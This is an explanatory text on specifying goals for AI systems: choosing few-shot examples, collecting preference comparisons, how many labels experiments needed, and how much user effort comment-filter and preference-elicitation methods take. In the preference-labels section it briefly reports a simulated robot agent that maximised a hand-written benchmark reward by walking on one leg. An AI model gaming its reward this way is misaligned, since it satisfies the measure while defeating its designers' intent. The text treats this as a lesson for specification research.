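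A prompt made up only of near misses is risky with small models. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) edited sentences to reverse their sentiment, for example by changing "can" to "can't" in "I can say … that this film is wonderful", and changed the labels to match. Llama-3.1-8B classified 98.2 per cent of ordinary sentences correctly when given 32 ordinary examples, but only 66.0 per cent when given 32 edited ones. The researchers suggest that the model treated the reversals as part of the rule.

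Mixing the two kinds avoided most of the damage. The same model still scored 96.9 per cent when half the examples, at random positions, were edited, and 94.9 per cent when three quarters were. The largest Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models were almost unaffected even when every example was edited. Using too many near misses is therefore a minor concern for a large current model, but including some ordinary cases has little downside.

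### Order, balance and number

*Order Matters* (2025) describes earlier work in which reordering the examples alone could change GPT-3's accuracy by tens of percentage points. No position is reliably the safest for difficult examples. When Qiu and colleagues edited 28 of the 32 examples, Llama-2-7B did worst with the edited ones last, next to the question (58.1 per cent, compared with 70.1 when they came first), while Llama-3.1-8B did worst with them first (85.2 per cent, compared with 92.8 when they came last). Both are small, older models. A practical check is to shuffle the examples several times and see whether the verdicts change.

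The order of the cases a model has to judge can matter even more. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) tested models on prompts containing many cases and found gaps of at least 40 points between the best and worst orders in every model, including Gemma 4 and Llama 4. So it is safer to have a filter judge one comment at a time.

One reason to balance the labels is that a random sample may contain no examples of the rarer one. If 3 per cent of comments are hostile, twelve random comments will include no hostile one about 69 per cent of the time. GPT-3 also tended to predict whichever label was more common in the prompt. In Datta and Prahallad's test, a balanced prompt didn't cause the opposite error of flagging half of everything. With six examples of each label, Claude flagged about 20 per cent of clients, and 22 per cent had actually defaulted. They didn't try an unbalanced prompt,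 so the test doesn't show that balance helped.

In Tong and colleagues' experiment, eight ambiguous pairs were no better than two, so counting the rules that still fit the examples is more useful than counting the examples. Adding examples may not make the results steadier either. *The Few-shot Dilemma* (2025) cites work in which additional examples raised performance but did little to reduce its variance.

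*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that GPT-5's accuracy at predicting which of two research ideas would succeed changed by less than one point when the prompt included three examples. Three examples can hardly teach a model how research turns out, but they have a better chance of showing it which of several rules it already knows a person means.

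### Putting a set together

For the versatile negotiator, the work could go in this order.

1. List the rules that fit all the examples so far, including dull ones such as the length of the negotiation or who spoke first. A language model can suggest rivals, as it can for a description. Asking it which rule it is following is less reliable, since the best models in Tamkin and colleagues' study often couldn't name a rule that they were applying correctly.
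2. Find a negotiation on which the remaining rules disagree, preferably one that splits them evenly, and judge it. Cross out the rules that give the wrong answer. Stop when the survivors differ only on negotiations that will never occur.
3. Include near misses of both labels. Four offers with one repeated is a narrow "no". Two offers that look identical but differ by one ball could be a narrow "yes". A model can draft these: in *BARRED* (2026), which produces training data for policy classifiers, a generator receives one aspect of the policy and a label, then writes a borderline case with a reason. One of its cases, for a rule about repeated messages, has two questions that differ only in "increase" and "decrease" and so don't count as a repeat.
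4. Add a one-line explanation that names the deciding feature, such as "No, because she made the second offer twice." An explanation like "No, because she was inflexible" fits several rules and leaves the ambiguity in place. Explanations also made a large difference in Kwon and colleagues' experiments.
5. Keep some ordinary cases of each label and shuffle the set.
6. Test the prompt on negotiations that it doesn't contain. Half should be ordinary ones, and half should be new cases on which the rival rules disagree. Score the halves separately, because a model that has learned "reaches agreement" may do well on the ordinary half. If it fails on the other half, state the rule in the description before adding more examples.

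## Collecting preference labels, and how many are needed

A person can name the deciding feature in an explanation only if she knows what it is. Someone who wants a simulated humanoid to "jump like a real human" can tell which of two jumps looks more natural, but may not know which movement of the hips or knees made the difference. She can still judge many pairs of jumps, and a reward model can learn from her judgements what the better ones have in common. Published experiments have used between about 50 and about 15,000 such judgements, and much of the difference seems to come from the learner's prior knowledge.

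### Scoring one pair

The reward model of Christiano and colleagues gives every moment of a clip a score and adds the scores up. If the totals for two clips are R₁ and R₂, the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that the person prefers the first clip:

P = exp(R₁) ÷ (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Suppose the totals are 2 and 1. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) is about 2.72, P = 7.39 ÷ (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. Similarly, the gap between two players' chess ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

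Training compares this prediction with the person's answer by means of a loss, a number that is larger the worse the scores fit:

loss = −[*y* × ln P + (1 − *y*) × ln(1 − P)]

Here *y* is 1 if she chose the first clip, 0 if she chose the second, and ½ if she declared a tie. For the pair above:

| Her answer | Loss | Push on the gap between the totals |
|---|---|---|
| First clip | 0.31 | widens it, with strength 0.27 |
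| Second clip | 1.31 | narrows it, with strength 0.73 |
| Tie | 0.81 | narrows it, with strength 0.23 |

An answer that contradicts the model's prediction therefore changes the scores almost three times as much as one that matches it. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total loss over all the pairs.

The formula handles careless answers badly. If the totals differ by 10, it gives the worse clip about one chance in 22,000 of being chosen, so a single mistaken click adds a loss of 10. Christiano and colleagues therefore allow for random answers, which keeps the probability of either answer at 5 per cent or more and limits the loss from one mistaken click to 3.

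### What a comparison conveys

Comparisons are a good way to convey weights between goals. The health official could put a bound on the weight she gives a lockdown day by choosing between two policies, without naming a number. If she values two policies nearly equally, her answers will vary when she is asked repeatedly, and the Bradley–Terry model uses that variation to estimate how close they are. But if she always gives the same answer, a wider gap between the policies always fits her answers a little better, so they set no upper limit on the gap. Comparisons are therefore more informative about the order of her preferences than about their strength.

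Preference labels also convey qualities that nobody thought to write down. *PEBBLE* (2021), which presents a method for learning from comparisons with fewer labels, reports that an agent controlling a two-legged robot, trained on the benchmark's hand-written reward, earned the maximum score while walking on one leg. After the researchers made 200 comparisons, the agent walked on both legs.

A comparison doesn't include the reason for the choice. If the walker in the preferred clip uses both legs, leans forward and moves more slowly, the label is evidence for rewarding all three. As with few-shot examples, only cases that separate those features can rule out the wrong ones.

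One remedy is to tell labellers the reason. For a four-legged simulated robot called Ant, Christiano and colleagues asked people to prefer clips in which it was standing upright. Human labels worked much better than labels computed from the true reward, apparently because preferring upright clips rewarded a useful step towards walking. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less helpful.

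The same researchers also tried fitting the reward model to exact scores instead of comparisons, using a formula to supply both the scores and the comparisons. On the simulated robots, comparisons worked much better, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much that the scores were hard to predict. On Atari games, where the researchers reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither was consistently better.

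### Locating one threshold

The Ultimatum Game is simple enough that we can calculate how many labels a learner needs. Suppose the player rejects every offer below a certain share of the sum, and this cut-off is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent. She labels *n* offers drawn at random from the same range. The learner can tell from her labels that the cut-off lies between the highest offer she rejects and the lowest she accepts.

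The *n* offers and the cut-off make *n* + 1 random points, which divide the range into *n* + 2 pieces. No point is special, so every piece has the same expected width, 1 ÷ (*n* + 2). The cut-off has one piece on each side of it, and the labels don't show where in those two pieces it lies. Therefore:

expected width of the remaining interval = 2 ÷ (*n* + 2)

With 10 labels, that is 2 ÷ 12, or about 17 percentage points, and with 38 labels it is 5 points. Halving the interval takes about twice as many labels.

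Well-chosen offers need far fewer labels. The learner first asks about an offer of 50 per cent, then one of 25 or 75 per cent, depending on the answer, and keeps halving the interval this way. Five answers narrow it to 100 ÷ 2⁵, or about 3 percentage points. Random offers would need 62 labels to do as well. Finding a cut-off between ten cents and $5 to within ten cents would take six questions instead of fifty.

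*The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) treats this procedure as learning a threshold and calls it information-theoretically optimal. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and it carries a full bit only if both answers were equally likely beforehand. Narrowing the range to 1/32 of its original size takes five bits, so no method can guarantee it with fewer than five answers.

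#### When some answers are wrong

If 20 per cent of the player's answers are wrong, each is worth much less:

information per answer = 1 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 + 0.8 × log₂ 0.8 ≈ 0.28 bits

Five bits then require at least 18 answers (5 ÷ 0.28, rounded up). *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) uses the same ratio, bits needed divided by bits per answer, as the natural target for such a search. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) proves a matching lower bound on the average number of questions, which is slightly lower if the learner is sometimes allowed to be wrong.

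Eighteen answers is a minimum, and simple methods need more. If the learner asks each of the five questions once, the chance that all five answers are right is 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent. If it asks each question seven times and takes the majority answer, it uses 35 answers and still picks the right interval only 84 per cent of the time.

#### Why most objectives need more

These figures apply only if the learner already knows that the player has a single cut-off and that it is a percentage, but she may not have an exact cut-off. Her mistakes must also be independent and equally common for all offers. In practice she would rarely be wrong about $1 out of $10 but often unsure about $3.20, and halving the interval moves the questions towards the offers she finds hardest. If 40 per cent of her answers near the cut-off are wrong, each answer there provides only about 0.03 bits, a tenth as much as before.

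Objectives with more parts need more information. If a reward has eight independent weights, narrowing each to one thirty-second of its range takes 40 bits. That requires at least 40 answers if all are correct, or 144 if a fifth of them are wrong. This assumes someone has already listed the eight features. A neural network that starts from raw positions and speeds also has to learn which features to weigh.

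Good questions are also harder to find for a robot, because its learner usually has to pick from clips of what the agent has already done and can't simply invent a question, such as an offer of 37.5 per cent. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different samples of the labels, drew ten times as many pairs as they needed, and showed people the pairs on which the models disagreed most. In some tasks this did worse than picking pairs at random. *PEBBLE* found that choosing uncertain pairs helped with a four-legged robot but brought no extra gain on two simpler ones.

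### Counts from experiments

*GoalLadder* (Zakharov and Whiteson, 2025) reports one of the largest counts, with the PEBBLE method needing about 15,000 labels on average to learn Metaworld tasks, in which a simulated robot arm opens a drawer or presses a button. Other counts are much smaller.

| Task | Labels | Who or what answered | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip by a one-legged robot | 900 | the researchers | Christiano and colleagues |
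| Backflip by a one-legged robot | 50 | the researchers | *PEBBLE* |
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 each | mostly contractors | Christiano and colleagues |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | contractors | Christiano and colleagues |
| Walking or running, three robots | 1,400 each | a formula | *PEBBLE* |
| Metaworld robot arm | about 15,000 on average | a formula | Zakharov and Whiteson |

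The label counts correspond to different levels of success. With 700 labels, the agents in the 2017 robotics tasks nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. With 5,500, the Atari agents matched or beat agents trained on the true reward in some games and fell well short in others. On Qbert, the agent trained on human labels didn't get past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. The backflips had no score to compare against, so the evidence of success is a video in which they look right.

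OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes the 900 answers used to train the first backflip as "900 bits of feedback". A choice between two clips carries at most one bit, so 900 bits is the maximum. If one answer in twenty is wrong, the error rate that Christiano and colleagues allow for, 900 answers carry at most about 640 bits.

PEBBLE's later backflip needed far fewer labels than the earlier one, although no common test compares the two. PEBBLE's agent first explores without any labels, earning reward for reaching unfamiliar positions, so the first clips a person sees already show varied behaviour. The method also keeps the agent's old experience and rescores it whenever the reward model changes. Both techniques save labels, and neither requires the agent to know anything about language.

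Labels from a formula are usually more useful than labels from people. In the 2017 robotics tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as formula labels to equally efficient, except on the Ant task. On Atari, human labels often did about as well as 40 per cent fewer formula labels. If wrong answers were the only cause of this gap, the human error rate would be about 8 per cent. But the researchers also suspect that contractors disagreed with each other and that labels sometimes came in too fast or too slowly.

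#### When to collect them, and how long a clip to show

Collecting all the labels in one large batch at the start works poorly. When Christiano and colleagues collected labels only at the beginning of training, one agent learned to avoid losing points at Pong but not to score any, and it repeated the same rally endlessly. The early clips presumably included few such rallies. The researchers normally spread the labels out, asking for them often at first and about half as often once training had run for twice as long.

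Longer clips were more informative per label but less informative per frame. People needed some time just to understand what they were looking at, and beyond that, labeling time grew in proportion to the clip's length. The researchers therefore tried to use the shortest clips for which labeling time grew this way, which were one or two seconds long.

Someone with a new task can test whether more labels would help, since the table can't give her the right number. She can set aside a third of her labels as a test set, train on 50, 100 and 200 of the rest, and compare how accurately each resulting model predicts the test labels. In the threshold example, the remaining interval roughly halves each time the number of labels doubles. If doubling the labels doesn't improve accuracy at all, something other than a shortage of labels is probably limiting it, such as inconsistent answers or a model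 that can't detect the relevant feature.

### What prior knowledge is worth

A learner with a good prior needs fewer answers. If it knows that cut-offs in the Ultimatum Game lie between 20 and 40 per cent, it has only a fifth of the range to search. This saves log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, so three well-chosen questions give about the same precision as five did before. With a fifth of the answers wrong, the minimum number of questions falls from 18 to 10. However, a wrong prior can lead to a wrong estimate. If the player's cut-off is 60 per cent, she rejects every offer the learner asks about, and the learner settles on a cut-off just under 40.

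Zakharov and Whiteson use a pretrained model to replace all the person's labels. They give Gemini 2.0 Flash a single instruction, such as "open the drawer", and have it compare pictures of the agent's progress, much as EARS has a language model judge pairs from a description. A chess-style rating system combines the answers so that one mistake doesn't decide the result. The agent learned the Metaworld tasks after about 4,500 comparisons. The method works only for goals that a single picture can show and that the instruction fully describes, which rules out a human-like jump on both counts.

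#### Telling the model which cases are equivalent

A person can also supply a fact about the task instead of labels. Koussios, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning*, start with a vision-language model, which turns pictures and text into lists of numbers that can be compared. The reward is how closely the current picture matches a goal such as "pole vertically upright on top of the cart". These rewards are noisy, so two equally good positions can get quite different scores.

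Their method, SAFT, adjusts about 0.2 per cent of the model's parameters so that its rewards follow a known regularity. For example, a pole leaning 15 degrees to the left is as good as one leaning 15 degrees to the right, so training pushes their rewards together while keeping the rewards for clearly different pictures apart. For tasks without such symmetry, SAFT can instead train the rewards to change in proportion to the agent's position and speed.

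The researchers then measured how many comparisons an otherwise similar model needed to match SAFT's performance.

| Task | Regularity supplied | Comparisons saved |
|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | Mirror images earn the same reward | 5,608 |
| Drive a car up a hill | Small changes in state bring small changes in reward | 670 |
| Move a robot arm to a target | Rotated views earn the same reward | 13,516 |
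| Turn a cube in a robot hand | Rotated views earn the same reward | 8,755 |

These savings are probably larger than a person would see. A formula answered the comparisons, and each pair consisted of two successive pictures from the same run. Such pictures are often nearly identical, so most pairs can't have been very informative, and fewer would presumably have been needed if they had been chosen better. The researchers also first trained the starting model on the true reward until it could partly solve each task, and a person with a vague objective has no such reward. On the pole task, though, SAFT also succeeded with an off-the-shelf model that failed without it.

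Koussios and colleagues caution that the method can't help a model that doesn't understand the scene at all. The method also requires someone to know which cases are equivalent. For a comment filter, the rule might be that changing the commenter's name shouldn't change the verdict, which is easier to state than a definition of hostility.

### A language model that rewrites the reward

In-Context Preference Learning (ICPL) keeps the person's judgement but uses it to choose among rewards that a language model has written. *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes four steps in each round.

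1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and some of the simulator's code, and writes six reward functions.
2. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains one agent on each function, and the program makes a video of each agent.
3. The person picks the best video and the worst.
4. GPT-4 receives the two functions behind those videos, with a record of how their parts behaved during training and how the winning function has changed between rounds. It then writes six new ones.

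After five rounds, the person picks the best of the five winners. The researchers count the whole process as 49 comparisons. Each round takes nine, five to find the best of six videos and four to find the worst of the remaining five. The five rounds therefore take 45, and the final choice adds four.

The person's answers contain at most 27 bits of information, far below the 900 of the first backflip. Each round has 30 possible combinations of best and worst, or 4.9 bits, and the final choice adds 2.3 bits. The rest of the reward has to come from information about running, balance and code that is already in GPT-4.

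#### What the 49 comparisons added

Yu and colleagues compared ICPL with three methods that train a reward model from scratch, including PEBBLE. In all of them, a formula supplied the preference labels in place of a person. The researchers also had GPT-4 write 30 reward functions without any feedback. Higher scores are better.

| Task | PEBBLE, 49 labels | PEBBLE, 15,000 labels | GPT-4, no feedback | ICPL, 49 labels |
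|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot runs (Ant) | 5.99 | 8.54 | 9.35 | 12.04 |
| Humanoid runs | 3.67 | 6.16 | 8.31 | 9.23 |
| Robot arm opens a cabinet | 0.05 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robot hand (ShadowHand) | 0.26 | 0.25 | 9.48 | 13.23 |
| Robot hand (Allegro) | 0.15 | 0.28 | 23.88 | 25.03 |

The paper concludes that ICPL needs at least 30 times fewer comparisons than the three other methods. But on every task that wasn't trivially easy, GPT-4 without feedback also beat all three, even when they had 15,000 labels. Most of the advantage therefore comes from GPT-4's prior knowledge, the task description and the simulator's code, and the preferences add less. On ShadowHand, giving PEBBLE 300 times as many labels barely changed its score, so a lack of labels can't be the main reason it failed.

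The "no feedback" column isn't quite free of judgements either. Each figure is the best score from five repetitions, and in each repetition the true score was used to pick the best of 30 functions. Without that score, a person would have to watch the 30 videos and choose. The other methods also got five repetitions, but each repetition produced only one reward model.

The benefit of preferences was less clear with real people. When five volunteers replaced the formula on five tasks, the scores were about 18 per cent better on average than GPT-4's without feedback. Most of that gain came from a flying robot whose scores varied enormously between runs. On the other four tasks, the average gain was about 9 per cent, and on two of those it was about 1 per cent. The volunteers' trials also used GPT-4o, whereas the scores without feedback appear to come from the older GPT-4, so the newer model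 may account for part of the gain.

#### A jump that nobody could define

The better evidence for preferences comes from a task without a formula, "to make humanoid jump like a real human". An earlier version of the paper, *ICPL* (2024), describes the task in more detail. Without guidance, the humanoid usually lifted one leg and pushed off with the other. This gets it off the ground, so it would pass a simple test of height.

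In the first round, the volunteer passed over such a jump and chose a video in which the humanoid tried to use both legs but never left the ground. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the humanoid was bending both legs and lowering its upper body before jumping. Twenty other people compared the ICPL jump with the best video from GPT-4 without feedback, which a volunteer had picked from five sets of 36 attempts. Seventeen preferred the ICPL jump. They all judged the same two videos, so the vote shows that this jump was better but not how often the method would produce one like it.

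The volunteer first chose a failed jump because it looked promising. That choice would have been a bad label for an ordinary reward model, which would have learned that staying on the ground is better than leaving it. ICPL can use such a choice because GPT-4 only needs a starting point for the next set of functions. Anyone who collects labels for both purposes should therefore ask "Which is better?" and "Which should we build on?" separately.

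ICPL needs few comparisons, but each round trains six new agents, so participants waited several hours before they could judge again. The method also depends on GPT-4 writing a varied first set of functions, because people can't select for a movement that doesn't appear, at least partly, in any video. The volunteers could only pick videos, but the researchers suggest also letting people explain their choices. Someone might then have written "use both legs" after the first round.

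## Counting the user's effort

An ICPL volunteer made 49 comparisons by the researchers' count, which excludes the hours of waiting between rounds. This figure is also hard to compare with counts of written paragraphs or explained examples, because each takes a very different amount of time. Writing a paragraph may take several minutes, while comparing two short clips may take only a few seconds. Giving an example with a typed reason presumably falls in between.

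### An hour of labels and an hour of comparisons

*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) timed several kinds of judgement on the same task. A simulated car had to cover as much of a race track as possible without driving onto the grass. The person giving feedback either labelled single moments of a clip or compared two clips, and in one version also said whether each clip was safe.

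| Judgement | Seconds each | Number used for the best model | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One moment is good, neutral or unsafe | 1.66 | 2,205 | 61 |
| One clip is better than another | 7.09 | 500 | 59 |
| The same, with a safety verdict | 7.88 | 500 | 66 |

Comparisons were more than four times as efficient as labels when measured by the number of judgements, but each kind of judgement took about an hour to produce its best model.

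Comparisons still gave better driving for the same amount of time. A user can give about 720 labels or 170 comparisons in twenty minutes, and with that much data, all the models trained on comparisons scored considerably higher than the one trained on labels. Someone counting bits would have expected the opposite, because a label with three possible answers carries up to 1.58 bits, and the 720 labels could therefore have carried almost seven times as much information as the 170 comparisons.

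The labels probably carried much less than that, because the person labelled successive moments of the same clip, which look alike. The 2,205 labels cover about 45 clips, whereas 500 comparisons involve 1,000 shorter ones. The labels and the comparisons also trained reward models of different designs, which may explain some of the gap.

The safety verdict is a form of explanation. If only one clip is safe, it wins automatically, and the reward model trains towards a probability of 1 that the person prefers it. If both are safe, the person picks one and the target is 0.75. Safety therefore counts for more than speed, because under the Bradley–Terry formula a target of 0.75 is met once the two clips' total rewards differ by ln 3, or about 1.1, while a target of 1 keeps pushing them further apart.

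These verdicts added about 0.8 seconds to each comparison. After 40 minutes, the car trained with them was the only one that stood out for staying off the grass, but it had a lower driving score than the car trained on comparisons that allowed ties.

The timings come mainly from one labeller. A second labeller took similar times, 6.4 seconds for a plain comparison and 8.1 seconds for one with a safety verdict. Both understood the rules of the task well, so a newcomer would probably be slower.

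### Effort and mistakes in one formula

Time is only half of what the person cares about, because a quick method may leave her with a poor filter. Li and colleagues put both halves into one cost:

cost = α × *C*(*s*) + β × *A*(*f*, *f̂*(*s*))

Here *s* is whatever the person supplied, and *C*(*s*) is the effort it took, measured for example by the number of words she typed. The function *f* is her own judgements, and *f̂*(*s*) is the model's. *A* is the average difference between them over a set of cases. The paper calls this term alignment, but as defined it measures disagreement, so lower is better. The weights α and β set how much effort and disagreement count, and the best method has the lowest weighted total, averaged over users.

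The right weights depend partly on how long the person will use the result. Suppose 15 more minutes of work would reduce a comment filter's error rate from 20 to 15 per cent, and each error takes five seconds of the owner's time in annoyance or repair. The improvement saves 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 seconds per comment, so the owner recovers the 900 seconds of work after 3,600 comments. The owner of a forum that gets 500 comments a year might as well stop, but the owner of a busy video channel could recover the time in a day.

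A minute of writing may also take more effort than a minute of clicking, in which case α should be higher for writing. Li and colleagues keep the time equal for every method and ask separately how demanding the work was, rather than trying to set the weights.

### Three tools, fifteen minutes each

In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) also fixed the time participants spent with each tool. The 37 participants, mostly undergraduates, had no programming experience. Each imagined being a YouTube creator whose videos on gun control had gone viral, and first marked 100 real comments "keep" or "remove" to provide a test set for the filters. All participants then spent 15 minutes with each of three tools, in random order, building a filter that matched their own taste.

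- With the labelling tool, they marked further comments, and a classifier learned from the marks. The tool chose the comments it was least sure about.
- With the rule tool, they listed phrases to remove, and could add exceptions. A language model suggested similar phrases.
- With the prompting tool, they described each kind of unwanted comment in ordinary language, with room for examples, and a 2023 version of GPT-4 applied the descriptions.

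People's tastes differed. For half of the comments, no more than 75 per cent of the people who judged them agreed with the majority verdict.

#### What the scores mean

The researchers compared the filters mainly by F1, which combines two other measures. Precision is the share of removed comments that the person wanted removed. Recall is the share of unwanted comments that the filter removed. The formula is

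F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

On average, participants marked 35 of their 100 comments for removal. Four imaginary filters show how the scores behave with that mix.

| Filter | Unwanted comments removed, of 35 | Wanted comments removed, of 65 | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes nothing | 0 | 0 | 65% | 0 |
| Cautious | 14 | 14 | 65% | 0.44 |
| Eager | 21 | 21 | 65% | 0.55 |
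| Removes everything | 35 | 65 | 35% | 0.52 |

Accuracy doesn't distinguish between the first three filters, even though the first is useless. F1 does, but it favours filters that remove more, so even the one that removes everything scores higher than the cautious one.

#### What the participants achieved

Prompting led on F1 throughout. The standard error of each difference is about 0.04.

| Minutes spent | Lead over labelling | Lead over rules |
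|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.159 | 0.155 |
| 10 | 0.159 | 0.133 |
| 15 | 0.141 | 0.105 |

Prompting's final lead came from recall, which was 0.205 higher than with labelling and 0.232 higher than with rules. Its precision didn't differ significantly from that of either other tool, and accuracy was almost identical for all three.

The result therefore resembles switching from the cautious filter to the eager one. With 35 unwanted comments, a gain of 0.205 in recall means catching about seven more of them. Since accuracy didn't change, the prompted filters must also have removed about seven more comments that the person wanted to keep.

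Whether that is an improvement depends on the person. One participant worried about ending up in an echo chamber and preferred to let some unpleasant comments through. Another said that missing a good comment hardly mattered, because there would always be more. A lower cut-off in the labelling tool would have removed more comments of both kinds, so part of prompting's lead may come from how readily each tool removed comments by default.

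With prompting, however, participants took on average only about five minutes to reach 95 per cent of their best F1, and about seven to reach 95 per cent of their best recall. After that they made fewer changes and gained little, while results with the rule and labelling tools started lower and kept improving slowly.

They stalled partly because GPT-4 applied their descriptions too broadly. One participant couldn't get it to distinguish threats from comments that merely contained the word "shoot". Another pasted an unwanted comment into the prompt as an example, but GPT-4 still let it through. Participants also tended to add new categories instead of tightening existing ones, because they found tightening harder. Several ended up writing lists of banned words, and many added examples, so the prompting results don't come from descriptions alone.

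A current model would probably follow such corrections better. It couldn't supply a distinction that the participant was unable to put into words.

#### What they found easy

Participants rated labelling as less mentally demanding and less frustrating than the other two tools. The tool they found easiest for communicating their wishes depended on what those wishes were.

- Those with an intuitive sense of what to remove, but no definition, found labelling easiest. One trusted an algorithm to find the pattern more than their own attempt to state it.
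- Those with a clear and general aim preferred prompting. For them, labelling was roundabout, and one participant who wanted to remove calls for violence couldn't find suitable comments to label.
- Those who wanted to avoid a particular topic, such as a recent bombing, found a short list of words easiest.

When participants ranked the tools for use in real life, no tool came out significantly ahead.

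The first group had a vague objective, and the tool that was easiest for them had the lowest average F1. Wang and colleagues don't report this group's scores separately, so prompting's lead may have been smaller, or absent, among those who struggled to say what they wanted.

Effort can also include distress. While building their filters, participants read an average of 133 comments with the labelling tool, 127 with the rule tool and 53 with the prompting tool. Someone who is making a filter because abuse upsets her may care more about how many comments she has to read than about how long the work takes.

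#### How much the learner explains

In the labelling tool, a pretrained model turned each comment into a list of numbers, and naive Bayes, a basic statistical classifier, learned from the participant's marks which numbers went with removal. GPT-4 had already learned a good deal about what people find offensive before it received any participant's prompt. The study therefore compares descriptions given to a strong learner with labels given to a weak one.

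Wang and colleagues paired each form of input with the kind of system that usually goes with it, and they acknowledge leaving other pairings untested. Giving GPT-4 the same 133 labels, or using them to fine-tune a language model, might have closed or reversed the gap. The study does show that a person with 15 minutes and these particular tools would catch more unwanted comments by prompting.

### Letting the model ask the questions

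The experiment by Li and colleagues avoids this problem because GPT-4 made the predictions for every method of supplying preferences. Each of the 388 participants used one method for five minutes in one of three domains: which online articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and what a valid email address looks like. They then judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 used what they had supplied earlier to estimate the probability that they would answer "yes" to each.

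Some participants wrote a paragraph. Others answered questions that GPT-4 made up as it went along, taking their earlier answers into account. The questions came in three forms:

- an invented case to judge, such as whether to accept the address user.name+alias@example.co.uk;
- a yes-or-no question about a general preference, such as whether the person likes articles on health and wellness;
- an open-ended question, such as which online communities the person belongs to and why.

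For articles, two more groups labelled real news stories, chosen either at random or to cover a variety of topics.

The score is the probability that GPT-4 gave to the person's actual answer, minus the probability it gave with no information about them. For example, if GPT-4 gave "yes" a probability of 0.8 and the person said no, that case scored 0.2 before the subtraction. The researchers calculated the score after every minute and took the area under the resulting curve, so a method did better if it was useful early.

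Yes-or-no questions did better than written paragraphs in all three domains, though in the bread domain the difference could have been due to chance. For articles, GPT-4's questions also did significantly better than labelling real stories, and the open-ended questions did especially well. A single answer about hobbies can be relevant to many stories, whereas a label on one story is informative mainly about similar ones.

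#### Less demanding than writing

Participants rated how mentally demanding their method was on a scale from 1 to 7. They generally found answering questions less demanding than writing a paragraph, and found judging cases and answering yes-or-no questions the easiest. Wang and colleagues also found that people preferred making small decisions to writing, but in their study the small decisions produced worse filters. When GPT-4 asked the questions, yes-or-no answers led to better predictions than writing did, presumably because a strong model chose the questions and interpreted the answers.

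Writers also overestimated how much they had covered. People who wrote about articles rated how fully their paragraph described their preferences at an average of 5.3 out of 7 before seeing the test cases and 3.9 afterwards. For the bread question, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8. A writer who stops when the description feels complete will therefore tend to stop too early.

In the email domain, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the written paragraphs than with no information. The difference may be noise, but some people did write rules they didn't follow. One wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu.

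#### How far the result goes

In the question study, each combination of method and domain had only 19 to 31 participants, so several differences aren't statistically reliable. Each person used only one method, so the effort ratings for different methods came from different people. In the study with three tools, each participant could compare labelling with prompting directly. The question study's participants were also all English speakers in the United States, and the researchers describe their bread scenario as very simple.

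Questions might also change what people want. Li and colleagues checked for this by comparing the test answers of people who had been questioned with those of people who had written a paragraph, and found no sign of a shift. People did report that the questions raised points they hadn't considered, particularly in the tasks about bread and email addresses.

Both studies used versions of GPT-4 from 2023. Newer models can probably ask better questions and infer more from a short answer, so five minutes of a user's time would yield higher accuracy. But they can't shorten by much the time a person needs to read a comment and decide.

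### Waiting and preparation

In their user studies, Wang and colleagues left waiting time out of the 15 minutes, and Li and colleagues subtracted the time GPT-4 took to respond. This is a fair way to compare how much thought the methods need, but users still have to wait. In pilot tests, Wang and colleagues tried asking GPT-4 several times about each prompt and taking the majority verdict, but they dropped this because people often waited more than five minutes for the results.

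The driving study has a more extreme case. ReQueST, an earlier method, uses optimisation to generate each clip the person labels, which took 3 minutes and 14 seconds per clip. The best ReQueST model needed 75 clips, so the person would have labelled for 102 minutes and waited for another 242. Kazantzidis and colleagues instead had the person drive in the learned simulator for about five minutes and cut the clips from that drive.

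Their own method also takes hidden effort. They built the simulator from 600 drives that they recorded themselves at the keyboard. If each took about 30 seconds, as the drives in the simulator did, recording them alone took about five hours. The researchers assume that such recordings would already exist in real use, which might be true for a delivery company but not for someone starting from nothing.

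Some judging also produced no labels. Two people who went through the same 600 pairs of clips both skipped 172 of them, often because the simulator had drawn something impossible or the choice was unclear.

### Labels spent on tuning

The number of examples in a few-shot prompt can understate the effort behind it. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, point out that researchers who report results from a handful of examples have often used many more labelled cases to choose the prompt. They call this tuned few-shot learning. In true few-shot learning, researchers have only the handful of examples and must use it to choose the prompt as well.

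To see how much the extra labels had helped, the researchers took 41 kinds of factual question, such as where someone was born, with about 12 wordings for each. Nine language models, the largest being GPT-3, answered with five examples in the prompt. The researchers then tried to pick the best wording using only those five examples. One way was cross-validation, which leaves out one example, puts the other four in the prompt, measures the probability the model gives to the missing answer, and repeats this until each example has been left out once.

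The wordings chosen this way were 5 to 7 percentage points less accurate than the best ones, which the researchers identified with held-out cases. The chosen wordings closed only 20 to 40 per cent of the gap between an average wording and the best. For most of the models, the chosen wording beat the average one only about 56 per cent of the time. Using as many as 40 examples to choose the wording did not consistently improve the results.

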